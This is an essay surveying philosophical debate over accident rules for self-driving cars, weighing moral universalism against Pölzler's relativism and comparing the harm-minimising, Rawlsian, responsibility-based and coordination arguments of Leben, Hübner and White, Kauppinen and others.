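# Accident rules for self-driving cars: one moral standard everywhere or each society's own, and where the moral uncertainty lies

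## Unavoidable accidents, and what universalism and relativism say about them

Philosophy journals began publishing papers on the ethics of self-driving car accidents in 2014. This young branch of applied ethics concerns what a car's program should do when the car can no longer avoid a crash but can still steer, and so affect who gets hurt. Writers often start from imagined cases. In one, a self-driving car's brakes fail as a boy crosses the road ahead against the signal. The car will kill him if it keeps straight on, but if it swerves right, it will kill an adult who is crossing with the signal. Pölzler (2021) takes this case from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people judged such crashes, and asks in *The Relativistic Car* whether the right answer depends on where the car is driving. Nearly all earlier writers had passed over this question, and Pölzler leaves it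 open.

### Accident rules

An accident rule is the part of a self-driving car's program that determines who bears the harm, or the risk of harm, when the car cannot avoid a crash. It might tell the car to minimise expected deaths, to protect passengers first, or to brake hard and stay in lane. A program with no special instruction for unavoidable crashes still has an accident rule in effect, because the car's behaviour will still affect who bears the harm.

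Better engineering will not remove the need for an accident rule. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, explains that these cars share the road with unpredictable pedestrians, cyclists, human drivers and animals, in all weather and on both good and bad roads. Even if every vehicle drove itself, a heavy car at speed could not always stop in time. Nyholm compares programming a car without an accident rule to leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic.

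The car also cannot simply hand control back to a person, because human reactions are often too slow. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* that drivers' reactions in accidents have mostly been fast and emotional, with little deliberation. A programmer or regulator has months to think about the same situation, and whatever they decide will run in every car that carries the software. This makes the choice of rule an ethical choice in a way that a panicking driver's swerve usually is not.

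*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts two fatal crashes involving automated cars. In 2016, a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, hit a white truck, and in 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. The Tesla's sensors had failed to distinguish the truck from the bright sky, and no accident rule can help with an obstacle that the car has not detected.

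The case of the boy and the adult is what philosophers call a trolley case, after the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, warn against relying on the resemblance. In a trolley case the philosopher stipulates the few facts that matter, sets legal and moral responsibility aside, and treats the outcome of each option as certain. People who write accident rules have to plan for situations they have not yet seen, take courts and insurers into account, and estimate the chance that a swerve will kill. So the boy/adult case is useful for testing principles, but it is a poor guide to the situations cars will ordinarily meet.

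### Which rule is right, and what would make it right

Someone who thinks the car should spare the boy because he has more of his life ahead of him is doing normative ethics, the study of what is right and wrong. So is someone who replies that the adult obeyed the signal and has the better claim. The familiar moral theories are also part of normative ethics. Utilitarians would choose the rule that does most for overall well-being. Kantians look for principles that could hold as universal laws and that treat nobody as a mere means. Contractualists ask what rules people would accept in an unforced agreement about how to live together.

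Metaethics concerns the status of all these answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* distinguishes normative theory, which deals with what is moral, from metaethics, which deals with what morality itself is. Two engineers could agree that the car should spare the boy but disagree about what makes that true. One might appeal to the value of the years he would lose, and the other to the fact that most people in the country think it should.

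Moral universalism is the view that one true morality applies to every person and group, whatever they believe. If it is right for the car to spare the boy in Vienna, it is right in the same circumstances in Beijing. The second engineer holds moral relativism, the view that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the beliefs or practices of some group. *Moral Relativism* (2004), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry last revised in June 2026, includes justification as well as truth in its definition. For a relativist, "the car should spare the boy" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, and there is no further fact about which society is right. Relativism differs from nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths, because relativists think there are many, each true relative to some group.

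To whom, though? A relativist has several choices to make before the view yields an accident rule.

If moral truth depended on each person's own beliefs, a position philosophers often call subjectivism, every car owner might need a separate rule. Some writers want cars to have an "ethical knob", a setting that the user can adjust. Pölzler's relativism does not support the knob, because it ties moral truth to the dominant beliefs of a society. A driver who disagrees with the majority is therefore mistaken in that society.

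Another distinction is between what people believe and what they do. Nearly everyone in a country might think drivers should protect children above all, yet nearly everyone might speed past schools. Pölzler goes by the beliefs, so the car should do what people there believe is right, even when they don't do it themselves.

The hardest choice is between agent relativism and appraiser relativism. Agent relativists judge an act by the standards of whoever performs it. Here that would presumably be the people who wrote the program, so a German company's cars would follow German beliefs everywhere in the world. Appraiser relativists use the standards of whoever is judging the act. Pölzler adopts this more common form, but adds that the appraisers who count are the people of the society where the car is driving, because their lives depend on the rule. Without this addition, an Austrian judging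 a crash in China would apply Austrian standards, and the theory would give her no reason to consult Chinese ones. Pölzler's reason for preferring the local people seems to be a moral one, and an appraiser relativist could reject it without inconsistency.

Given these choices, the two views lead to different designs. A universalist car follows the same accident rule everywhere, within local law, and the rule is justified without appeal to local moral beliefs. A relativist car follows the dominant moral beliefs of the society it is driving in, so it may have to change its rule at a border.

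A car that behaves differently in different countries may still be following a universalist standard rather than a relativist one. Suppose a universalist holds that cars should favour whoever has the right of way. Right-of-way laws differ between countries, so the same pedestrian might be safer in one country than in another, even though the cars follow the same principle in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who thinks polygamy is right where it has good consequences and wrong where it has bad ones. That person is applying one standard to two sets of circumstances.

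Universalism is also distinct from moral realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes realists as holding that whether slavery is wrong does not depend on what the person judging it thinks or what that person's community accepts. Realism is therefore a claim about what moral truth depends on, while universalism is a claim about whom it applies to. A philosopher could think that morality is a human construction, based on an agreement that any rational person would accept, and still think that it binds everybody.

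Tolerance is a separate matter. Here it means having a policy of not interfering with a practice one thinks is wrong. A universalist can think that another country's accident rule is a moral mistake and that outsiders should still leave it alone.

### Four ways to be unsure

A person writing an accident rule may be unsure about several quite different things, and more data will help with only some of them.

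Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of ordinary facts. The engineers may not know whether the adult would survive the swerve.

Moral uncertainty would remain even if the engineers knew all such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines it as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to the facts to which one applies them. Even with a perfect forecast of both outcomes, the engineers may not know whether crossing against the signal weakens the boy's claim to protection. People outside philosophy also seem to distinguish moral from factual uncertainty. In a dissertation on the subject, Theisen found two psychological dimensions in lay people's thinking that closely track the distinction.

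The engineers may also be uncertain at a higher, metaethical level about whether the question of the boy and the adult has a single answer for all societies or a separate answer for each.

Conceptual uncertainty is uncertainty about how to define a theory's terms. Suppose they have settled on relativism and want to follow what the local society believes about the boy. If the car is in Munich, that society could be Bavaria, Germany, or a cultural region that covers much of Europe. A survey cannot settle this, because the people running it must define the society before they know whom to ask.

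What a population thinks about the case is an empirical question for both universalists and relativists. A relativist can conclude from the answer what is right in that society, because on that view the majority's belief determines it. A universalist would still have to work out whether the majority is correct.

### Whether the metaethical question matters in practice

An engineer might wonder why any of this should affect the code. Pölzler gives two reasons.

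The first difference is in how they justify a rule. A universalist who says that the car should kill the boy has to defend this with arguments that do not depend on what any society thinks, such as utilitarian or contractualist ones, while a relativist has to show that most people in the society believe it. Pölzler thinks this difference matters in practice even when both sides recommend the same rule, because the reasons behind a rule will probably influence whether customers accept the cars and how governments regulate them. This is plausible, though Pölzler offers no evidence for it.

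The second reason concerns the content of the rule, and it applies only if moral beliefs differ between societies. Suppose most people in society A believe that an action is right and most people in society B believe that it is wrong. Relativism then entails that the action is right for A and wrong for B. A universalist has to say that it is right for both or wrong for both, so the two views disagree about one of the societies. Pölzler thinks that beliefs about car accidents probably do differ in this way, since surveys have found differences between regions, and that the law leaves enough situations open for the disagreement to matter.

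If every society believed the same thing, the argument would no longer show that universalism and relativism must lead to different rules. They still could, because a universalist may think that every society is wrong.

Pölzler's claim conflicts with an old view of metaethics as mere commentary on moral debate. Schroeder (2015), in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics*, quotes a textbook that compares the metaethicist to a football pundit, who neither kicks the ball nor interprets the rules for the players. Schroeder argues that the comparison fits some metaethical theories but not relativism. The claim that moral truth varies with one's perspective leaves every practical question open, but relativism is incomplete as a theory until it specifies what moral truth depends on. In Pölzler's version, "killing the boy is wrong" is true relative to a society if and only if most of its members believe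 that killing the boy is wrong. If our perspective is that of society A, we must then accept that killing the boy is wrong if and only if most members of A believe that it is. This is a general claim about right and wrong, of the same type as the utilitarian's claim that an act is wrong if and only if it fails to maximise happiness. Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, likewise places relativism alongside utilitarianism, with the difference that relativism makes right and wrong depend on what people think instead of on how much well-being results.

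Pölzler's second reason has a gap. A universalist might hold, as the one principle valid everywhere, that cars should follow the moral beliefs of the people they endanger. This universalist would write the same rules for A and B as a relativist would, but would call both of them applications of a universal truth. Differing beliefs lead universalists and relativists to different rules only if the universalist thinks that the right treatment of the boy does not depend on what the local population believes about it. The usual universalist theories do imply this, so the argument applies to most of them.

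Pölzler spends more time on the objection about tolerance. A tolerant universalist may think that cars everywhere ought to kill the adult, but also that it is wrong to convert or interfere with a society that prefers to kill the boy. The relativist would leave that society alone too, so the dispute between them seems to make no practical difference to how cars behave.

Pölzler agrees that universalists can be tolerant, and thinks they should be. The reply is that nothing in universalism makes them tolerant, but nothing in relativism does either. The claim that people ought to be tolerant is itself a moral judgement, and on the relativist view it may be false relative to some societies. If most people in a country believed that they should force their accident rule on their neighbours, they would be right to do so relative to that country's standards. Relativists who want tolerance therefore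 need a further principle. David Wong, a defender of relativism, once proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them. That test is hard to meet if the other society does not share the values we would appeal to.

Neither view is logically connected to tolerance, so Pölzler turns to psychology and cites several studies suggesting that universalists are less tolerant of people who disagree with them. If so, universalists are more likely, other things being equal, to try to change another country's accident rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes this research more cautiously. It reports some correlation between accepting relativism and being tolerant, and some between regarding a moral issue as objective and being less tolerant of disagreement about it, but says that other factors clearly matter too. Correlations among individuals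 are also weak evidence of what carmakers and transport ministries will do.

A better reply does not need the psychology. Tolerance means leaving other people's actions alone, but a company that sells cars abroad is itself acting. Suppose its directors are universalists who think the car should kill the adult, and their customers live in a society that would rather it killed the boy. The directors can install their own rule and impose it on people who reject it, or they can install the local rule and build a car that does what they believe is wrong. They can also choose not to sell there. Their tolerance does not settle which of these they should do. Relativist directors would not have this problem.

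## The case for one accident rule everywhere

Most writers on accident rules have assumed universalism without arguing for it, as Pölzler points out. Their work can still be used to defend it, and they have made several competing proposals for what the one right rule would be.

### Why a border should not matter

Suppose a woman cycles from Austria into Germany, and just past the border a self-driving car with failed brakes comes up behind her. She has the same body and the same life ahead of her as she had a minute earlier in Austria. All that may have changed is what the people around her think about whom a car should spare, and to a universalist, that kind of fact should not weaken her claim not to be killed by the car.

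Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, holds that people can lose a right against harm through something they have done, such as voluntarily creating a danger. The cyclist does nothing like that by entering a country where most people think cyclists should come last. A relativist can answer that her claim to protection always depended on shared beliefs, so it changes when they do. The example cannot refute this, because whether her claim depends on shared beliefs is the point in dispute. But the relativist must then accept that a majority can weaken a minority's claim to protection just by thinking less of that minority.

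Whole societies have also been terribly wrong. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, observes that a considerable number of people throughout history grew up approving of slavery, genocide and torture. Leben is warning engineers against training machines on human moral judgements, but the warning applies equally to a car that follows its own society's moral views, since those are human judgements too. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) quotes the philosopher Geoff Keeling, who argues similarly that if a society collectively decides its cars should act on immoral principles, there is a moral reason to reject the decision. The argument is persuasive because most people are more certain that slavery was wrong, even where nearly everyone approved of it, than they are of any theory in metaethics.

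Leben argues that there can be a single right answer because morality developed to solve a practical problem, getting self-interested creatures to cooperate. Some solutions work better than others whatever anyone thinks of them, just as some bridges stand and others fall. Ancient China and ancient India had different traditions of bridge-building, but an engineer can work out what will stand without consulting either. The comparison has a weakness, though, because a bridge over a gorge needs a different design from a bridge over a marsh, and the best way of sustaining cooperation might also vary from one society to another.

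A further argument is that an accident rule should be justifiable to its victims. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, describe it as a well-accepted liberal principle that a mandatory rule must be one that no member of society could reasonably reject. By that standard, telling a victim that most people in her society think she should be the one harmed is a poor justification, because it gives her no reason to agree.

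This requirement does not by itself establish universalism, however. Brändle and Schmidt draw on John Rawls's political philosophy and want regulation to rest on moral commitments that all reasonable citizens of a particular democratic society share. They expect some societies to have more common ground than others, so their approach could justify different rules in different countries. It also leaves out foreign visitors, who face the same risk of being killed by the car as citizens do.

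At most, these arguments show that local opinion alone cannot make it right to kill someone. They would support a minimum set of human rights that applies everywhere just as well as a complete accident rule, and anyone who wants a single rule still has to say what that rule should be.

### Minimising harm or protecting the worst-off

In one hypothetical case, a car's brakes fail as it approaches six people. If it stays in its lane, five of them each have a 60% chance of surviving, and the sixth has a 95% chance. If it swerves, the five each have a 95% chance, and the sixth has a 50% chance.

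The most familiar rule is to minimise expected harm. If we count only deaths, someone with a 0.6 probability of surviving adds 0.4 expected deaths. Staying therefore leads to 5 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 2.05 expected deaths and swerving leads to 5 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.75, so a car following this rule swerves. The rule counts everyone equally, and over many such crashes it would save an average of more than one life per crash.

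Leben's rule gives the opposite answer. It comes from Rawls's idea that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Rawls thought that people in this position would choose the arrangement whose worst-off member does best, a principle known as maximin. Leben applies it to probabilities of survival:

1. For each action, find the lowest probability of survival that it gives anyone.
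2. Choose the action for which this lowest figure is highest.
3. If two actions tie, delete one instance of the tied figure from each and start again with the figures that remain.
4. If no figures remain, choose at random.

In the six-person case, the lowest figure is 0.6 if the car stays and 0.5 if it swerves. The two aren't tied, so the car stays, which results in 1.3 more expected deaths than swerving.

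Leben changed Step 3 so that the number of people at risk can break a tie. In an earlier version, from 2017, the car deleted every instance of the tied figure. Suppose it must leave either one person or five people with the same low chance of survival, while everyone else is equally safe. Under the earlier rule, the car deletes all the low figures on both sides, which leaves no difference between the options, and chooses at random. Under the current rule, which economists call leximin, it deletes one low figure from each side. Only the option that endangers five people still has low figures, so the car rejects that option and saves the five.

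Leben switched to leximin after noticing that the old version could rank giving three people 1, 2 and 2 units of some good the same as giving them 1, 1 and 2. The first distribution is better for one person and worse for nobody, so any sensible rule should rank it higher, as leximin always does.

Both rules start from the same information. Leben's design estimates the risk of harm to each person on each path the car could take, using the relative speed and angle of the collision and how well protected the person is. Suppose one path would expose a cyclist to a risk of 80 and the car's passenger to a risk of 10. A utilitarian car adds these to score the path at 90, while Leben's Rawlsian car takes the higher figure, 80. A purely selfish car would count only the passenger's 10. Leben predicts that utilitarian cars would have fewer collisions overall, while Rawlsian cars might have fewer fatal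 ones, and suggests simulating millions of interactions to find out.

### Objections to Leben's rule

Small differences in estimated survival chances can change whom the car hits, with large effects on the expected number of deaths. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a case in which a car must either hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 0.05 chance of survival, or hit a wall, leaving its passenger with a 0.01 chance. Anyone the car avoids has a 0.99 chance. Leben's car hits the pedestrians, so 3.81 deaths are expected instead of 1.03. If the 0.05 and 0.01 were swapped, it would hit the wall, while a harm-minimising car would hit the wall in both cases.

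Leximin does not help here, because it takes the number of people affected into account only when the lowest figures are exactly equal, which will almost never happen with estimates from a car's sensors.

More fundamentally, Keeling questions whether people behind the veil would choose this rule at all. The economist John Harsanyi had already raised this problem for Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to take. The flight carries a tiny risk of death, and Harsanyi assumes the risk of dying from any other cause is zero. The worst possible outcome of choosing Chicago is death, while the worst outcome of staying is a dull job. Under maximin, you should therefore stay in New York, however good the Chicago job and however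 safe the plane.

Keeling makes this point using continuity, a standard condition on rational preference. If you prefer A to B and B to C, you should be willing to risk C for the sake of A, rather than settle for B, when the chance of C is small enough. Someone who follows maximin judges each option by its worst possible outcome, so they would refuse any chance of C, however small. If rational people accept continuity, they will not choose maximin.

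Leben's book contains a partial reply. Leben allows people to accept risks for themselves, such as the risk of flying, and treats their consent as overriding the default assumptions about what they value. But he concedes that a car will almost never have time to consult anyone before a collision, so the reply cannot defend the rule in the cases the rule was designed for.

A better defence of maximin would deny that an accident rule is a gamble by one person. If the car swerves, one person bears the danger and five others benefit. A self-interested chooser who might have been any of the six would accept those odds, but that does not compensate the person endangered. Leben raises a related objection to Harsanyi's approach, that it lets the happiness of many people outweigh the suffering of one. This defence is a serious moral argument, but it abandons the claim that maximin is simply what a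 rational person would choose behind the veil.

Keeling also questions what the rule distributes. Rawls was concerned with "primary goods", things that people want whatever else they want. Survival is plausibly one of these, but a probability of survival is not obviously one. In the six-person case, someone with a 0.6 chance of survival will either live or die. If the six outcomes are independent, the chance that everyone survives is about 7% if the car stays and about 39% if it swerves. Someone who cares about how the worst-off person actually fares, and not about that person's odds beforehand, should therefore want the car to swerve. Under Leben's rule the car stays, because the rule depends on each person's odds taken separately.

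Another defense of staying compares what each person stands to lose. Swerving lowers the sixth person's chance of survival by 0.45, while staying lowers each of the others' by 0.35. Contractualists in the tradition of T. M. Scanlon weigh objections one person at a time and do not add them together. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) adopts this restriction for its own proposal. On that approach the sixth person has the strongest objection, so the car should stay. But if swerving reduced her chance only to 0.65, her objection would be weaker than theirs and the car should swerve. That seems a better way to treat her than looking only at who has the lowest chance of survival, though it still ignores that there are five people on the other side.

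The remaining objections to Leben are easier to answer. One is that the rule rewards fragility, since a cyclist without a helmet is less likely to survive a crash and the car will therefore try harder to avoid her. Leben replies that such crashes are rare and that a helmet is still worth wearing for all other occasions. Another objection is that the rule can let more people die, which is counterintuitive. Leben answers that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results when followed consistently. That is probably true, but one could defend almost any rule this way, and some results are much harder to accept than others.

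### Limits on redirecting harm, and responsibility for risk

Under both rules so far, it makes no difference how the six people came to be in danger. Many philosophers think it matters whether the car would be killing someone or failing to save someone.

In the classic argument, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. This would minimise deaths, but almost everyone thinks it would be wrong. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, explained this by distinguishing a negative duty not to harm people from a positive duty to help them. When the two conflict and the stakes are similar, the negative duty normally takes priority, even if more people need help. If a doctor has one large dose of a drug that could save either one patient or five, only positive duties are at stake, and the doctor may save the five.

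In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) adapts the point to cars. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, which would kill him, or it can brake, and he will hit and kill the pedestrians. Keeling thinks braking is morally permissible. If so, minimising harm cannot be all that matters.

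Hübner and White turn this into a rule that cars should minimise harm among the people already involved in an accident, but should not draw in uninvolved people to do it, for example by ploughing into a roadside café. They offer two ways of deciding who is uninvolved. Under the first, which follows Foot, people are uninvolved if they would be unaffected if the car took no action. Under the second, which comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on the claims people have against each other, people are uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe where they are and have not chosen to take part in traffic. A cyclist in the next lane may be uninvolved by Foot's test but involved by Thomson's. Hübner and White do not choose between the tests, so an engineer could not yet program their rule.

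Foot's distinction is also hard to apply to cars. Foot thought that the driver of a runaway trolley would kill someone either way, and so should kill as few as possible. A self-driving car that stays in its lane and runs over five people seems to be in the same position as that driver. Hübner and White reply that the program's designer is more like a bystander who finds the trolley already running. This is hard to believe of a company that built the car and put it on the road.

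Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Most people think it permissible to divert a trolley from five people onto one, but not to push a heavy person off a footbridge to stop it. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a difference between such cases that both explains these reactions and seems morally important. Königs doesn't expect them to find one, and concludes that people working on self-driving cars should distrust intuitions about particular cases and rely on more general judgements. If he is right, both the argument from the motorcyclist and the complaint that Leben's results are counterintuitive are weaker.

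Kauppinen starts from the general judgement that it is unfair for an innocent person to be harmed by a risk that somebody else chose to take. In one example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where a man is walking. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not steer towards him, even to save three people. The students do not deserve to die, but they created the danger, and letting them bear it would not wrong them.

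A companion example replaces the students with marathon runners whom a misleading sign has sent onto an open road. The runners have also caused the danger, but they could not have known. Their bad luck is like the pedestrian's, rather than that of a gambler who loses a bet. Where nobody is responsible, Kauppinen thinks the driver should generally minimise harm, ignoring any harms too minor to compete with the most serious ones. For example, no number of damaged parked cars would justify maiming a cyclist.

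This view implies that the person using a self-driving car should, by default, bear more of the risk than an innocent outsider. It also requires information that cars may not have. A human driver may see at a glance that the people in the road are drunk students or lost runners, and Kauppinen counts this advantage as a reason to restrict self-driving cars where they have to mix with people.

### The argument from coordination

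A more practical argument for a common rule is that drivers would be worse off if everyone chose their own. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers decide how far their car should favour them over other people. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue against personal settings in general and think governments should impose a mandatory one, because a free choice would leave even selfish people worse off. Hübner and White set out the reasoning in detail.

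Suppose that owners can choose between a selfish setting, which protects the car's occupants above all, and one that minimises total harm. In an invented example, two cars are about to crash. Each owner has a 10% chance of dying if both cars minimise harm, and a 20% chance if both are selfish. If only one is selfish, its owner's risk is 5% and the other's is 30%. Each owner is safer with the selfish setting whatever the other chooses, because it lowers the risk from 10% to 5% if the other car minimises harm, and from 30% to 20% if the other car is selfish. Both therefore choose it and face a 20% risk, when they could have faced 10% by both choosing to minimise harm.

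Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It affects decent people as well as selfish ones, because someone who would gladly minimise harm if others did may not want to be the only one making the sacrifice. A law that requires everyone to use the same setting solves the problem.

A law requiring Leben's rule could also solve the dilemma, so Gogoll and Müller need a further argument to show what the setting should be. They argue that people cannot know what position they will occupy in a future accident and so should treat every position as equally likely. Harsanyi had used the same idea to argue for utilitarianism. If there are n positions and position i gives a person utility Uᵢ, the expected utility of a random position is (U₁ + … + Uₙ)/n, which is also the average utility of the positions. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people in the earlier case has about a 66% chance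 of surviving if the car stays on course and about an 88% chance if it swerves, so she should want it to swerve.

Hübner and White object that this reasoning also supports unacceptable conclusions. The philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery that would pick healthy people at random and kill them for their organs, saving more lives than it took. A self-interested person who did not know whether she would need an organ should apparently vote for it.

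The assumption of equal ignorance is also doubtful. Harsanyi made it a moral requirement so that the choice would be fair. Gogoll and Müller present it as a fact about people's situation, but it is often false. A person who cannot afford a car knows she is more likely to be the pedestrian than the passenger, so she has a selfish reason to want cars that favour pedestrians.

Requiring self-driving cars to sacrifice their occupants to save more people would not necessarily save lives overall. Hübner and White cite survey research in which most people praised such cars but said they would not buy one and opposed making them compulsory. If a mandate put people off self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, the delay in adoption could cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

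*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both the knob and the mandate and argues for no ethics setting. But a car without one would still have an accident rule in effect.

Even if the argument for a mandatory setting succeeds, it does not favour universalism over relativism. Pölzler replies that relativist cars would also be uniform within each society. Every car in Germany would follow the dominant German beliefs, whoever owned it, and an Austrian car entering Germany would switch to the German rule. Nobody could gain an advantage by choosing a more selfish setting than other people on the same road. The need for coordination is a reason not to let owners choose their own settings, but it does not require the same rule in every society, because drivers in Munich do not need to coordinate with drivers in Shanghai.

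Countries might have one reason to coordinate their accident rules. If every society had its cars favour its own citizens over foreigners, everyone would be in more danger when travelling abroad, and all the societies might be better off agreeing to stop. That would be a reason for a treaty about visitors, but not for a complete accident rule that applies everywhere.

### The rules disagree

The six-person case becomes harder for the universalist when we ask who the six people are. The table lists the answers for three versions of the case, all with the same probabilities.

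| Rule | All blameless; the sixth is on the pavement | The five ran recklessly into the road; the sixth is on the pavement | The five are blameless pedestrians in the road; the sixth is the car's passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Leben's Rawlsian rule | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Hübner and White's protection of the uninvolved | Stay | Stay | Stay by Foot's test, swerve by Thomson's |
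| Kauppinen's responsibility rule | Swerve | Stay | Swerve |

The rules do not all agree in any of the three versions. This disagreement is compatible with universalism, because there can be a right answer that nobody has yet established. Leben, Keeling and Kauppinen were working at universities in the United States, Britain and Finland, but they draw on much the same philosophical tradition, so their disagreement is not a clash of cultures. A universalist carmaker has to install some rule, however, and Evans and colleagues describe the question of the ideal policy as still "glaringly open".

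Brändle and Schmidt think a government cannot legitimately base its regulations on just one of the moral doctrines that reasonable citizens hold. A regulator could instead weigh the theories by how likely each is to be correct, though that method has its own difficulties. The arguments about the cyclist at the border and about slavery cannot show which of the four rules to choose, because none of the rules makes a person's protection depend on what her neighbours believe.

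## The case for following each society's moral beliefs, and the main objections

A relativist would say that all four rules leave out what matters, the moral beliefs of the people around the car.

### How the relativist car would behave

Pölzler imagines a car driving from Russia into China. The Moral Machine researchers grouped countries by how people there answered the survey, placing Russia in a Western cluster and China in an Eastern one. Respondents in the Eastern cluster gave less weight to sparing younger people over older ones. If those answers reflect what people in the two countries believe, the car should give less weight to sparing younger people once it enters China, and more again when it returns to Russia.

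Two societies can weigh youth differently and still agree on whom to spare. Suppose the car gives each pedestrian points and spares whoever has more. With invented numbers, the adult gets 4 points for crossing with the signal, and the boy gets points for his youth, 7 in Russia and 5 in China. The car spares the boy in both countries. It would kill him only where people valued youth at less than 4 points.

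The rule changes with local opinion, not with the owner's wishes or the maker's nationality. If Chinese opinion shifted, every car in China would need new weights.

Pölzler points out that even if relativism is true, a rule might be technically or politically infeasible or have bad non-moral effects, and that these considerations can sometimes outweigh moral ones. So the case for building such a car includes both arguments that relativism is true and arguments that the car would be useful.

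### Relativism as philosophers have defended it

Pölzler uses a deliberately simple version of relativism and names Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz and David Velleman as defenders of more complex ones.

Harman compared morality to motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. Similarly, an action can be wrong relative to one moral framework and permissible relative to another. Harman thought these frameworks grow out of implicit agreements, in which people intend to follow a rule provided that others do too. He used this to explain why most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them, a distinction Foot relied on. Everyone gains from an agreement not to harm others, but the rich and strong would gain much less from an agreement to help, because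 they would do most of the helping. We would therefore expect a bargain between people of unequal power to produce a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help.

Prinz thinks moral judgements rest on sentiments, which are lasting dispositions to feel emotions such as guilt and indignation. In his view, upbringing trains these sentiments, so what is wrong varies with the emotional training of the person judging. Velleman starts from the shared ways of acting through which members of a community make sense of one another. He thinks people's reasons for acting depend on this shared way of life, and that nobody can assess those reasons from outside all ways of life.

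Pölzler's car would follow what most people believe is right, even where their feelings or habits differ from that belief. A car built on Prinz's theory would take those feelings into account. For a car built on Harman's theory, the programmer would need to know the terms on which drivers and pedestrians already live together, which a survey of opinions might miss.

### The argument from moral diversity

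The best-known argument for relativism starts from the fact that societies disagree about morality. They seem to differ about how cars should treat the young and the old, and about how much loyalty, authority and purity matter compared with care and fairness. If one morality applied to everyone, at least one society would be wrong whenever two disagreed. Defenders find it hard to believe that whole societies could be so widely mistaken, and think it more likely that moral truth differs between societies.

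Universalists can reply that much of this disagreement is about facts. Two people who disagree about abortion may share all their moral principles and differ only over whether a fetus can feel pain or whether God has forbidden abortion. People could disagree about the boy and the adult for the same kind of reason. They may see the boy as blameless if they live in a city where the pedestrian signals rarely work and everybody ignores them, and as reckless if they live where the signals work. Both groups could agree that reckless people have a weaker claim to protection. The Moral Machine's scenarios specify who will die, but respondents may fill in details like these from their own experience.

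It can also be unclear whether people's answers express moral judgements. One team of researchers compared eight traditional small-scale societies with two Western ones and reported that the effect of a person's intentions on how others judged their actions varied widely, and that in some cases there was no effect. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* quotes this result and questions whether it shows anything about moral judgement. The doubt is reasonable, because people who ignore intentions when deciding who must pay for damage might still care about them when deciding who did wrong.

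Universalists can also explain how a whole society could go wrong, since people reason badly and favour themselves. Slave owners had an interest in believing that slavery was acceptable, and a society whose most influential people travel by car may find reasons for cars to protect their passengers. If self-interest explains a belief, its popularity is weak evidence that it is true.

Societies may also disagree less deeply than they appear to. *Scratching the structure of moral agency* (2023) cites evidence from psychology and anthropology that most people across cultures accept a limited number of core values, including benevolence, justice, loyalty and respect for authority. This evidence supports universalism in general more than it supports using one accident rule everywhere. People in Russia and China may all value both young lives and obedience to traffic signals, but whoever writes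 the rule has to decide which matters more when the two conflict.

Nihilists explain moral diversity by denying that there are any moral truths for societies to agree on. Pölzler accepts that the argument needs answers to nihilism and to the claims that societies disagree about facts rather than morals, or that bias explains their disagreement. He thinks early research suggests that such answers exist.

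Disagreement within a society raises a further difficulty, which Pölzler treats mainly as a problem of how to define a majority. Suppose 55% of people in China thought the car should spare the boy and 45% thought it should spare the adult. On Pölzler's definition, the 45%, more than 600 million people, are mistaken simply because they are outnumbered. Relativists who accept this result can't easily reject universalism on the ground that it might imply that all nine million Austrians are wrong. They could reduce the number of people counted as mistaken by choosing smaller groups whose members agree, but if they keep doing so, they will end up with a separate moral truth for each person and with the owner-adjustable car they wanted to avoid.

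### The argument from what ordinary people think

Pölzler also argues that a theory of what "wrong" means should fit how ordinary people think about wrongness, or it will be a theory of something else. Universalists used to say that ordinary thinking favored their view, and early experiments supported them. In a 2008 study, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants that someone else disagreed with them about various moral statements. In 70% of cases, participants answered that the other person was surely mistaken.

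Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that such experiments made people think only of others like themselves. Americans will probably call someone mistaken for denying that January is a winter month, until they learn that the person is Australian. People might be relativists about morality in the same way, but show it only when they think about very different ways of life.

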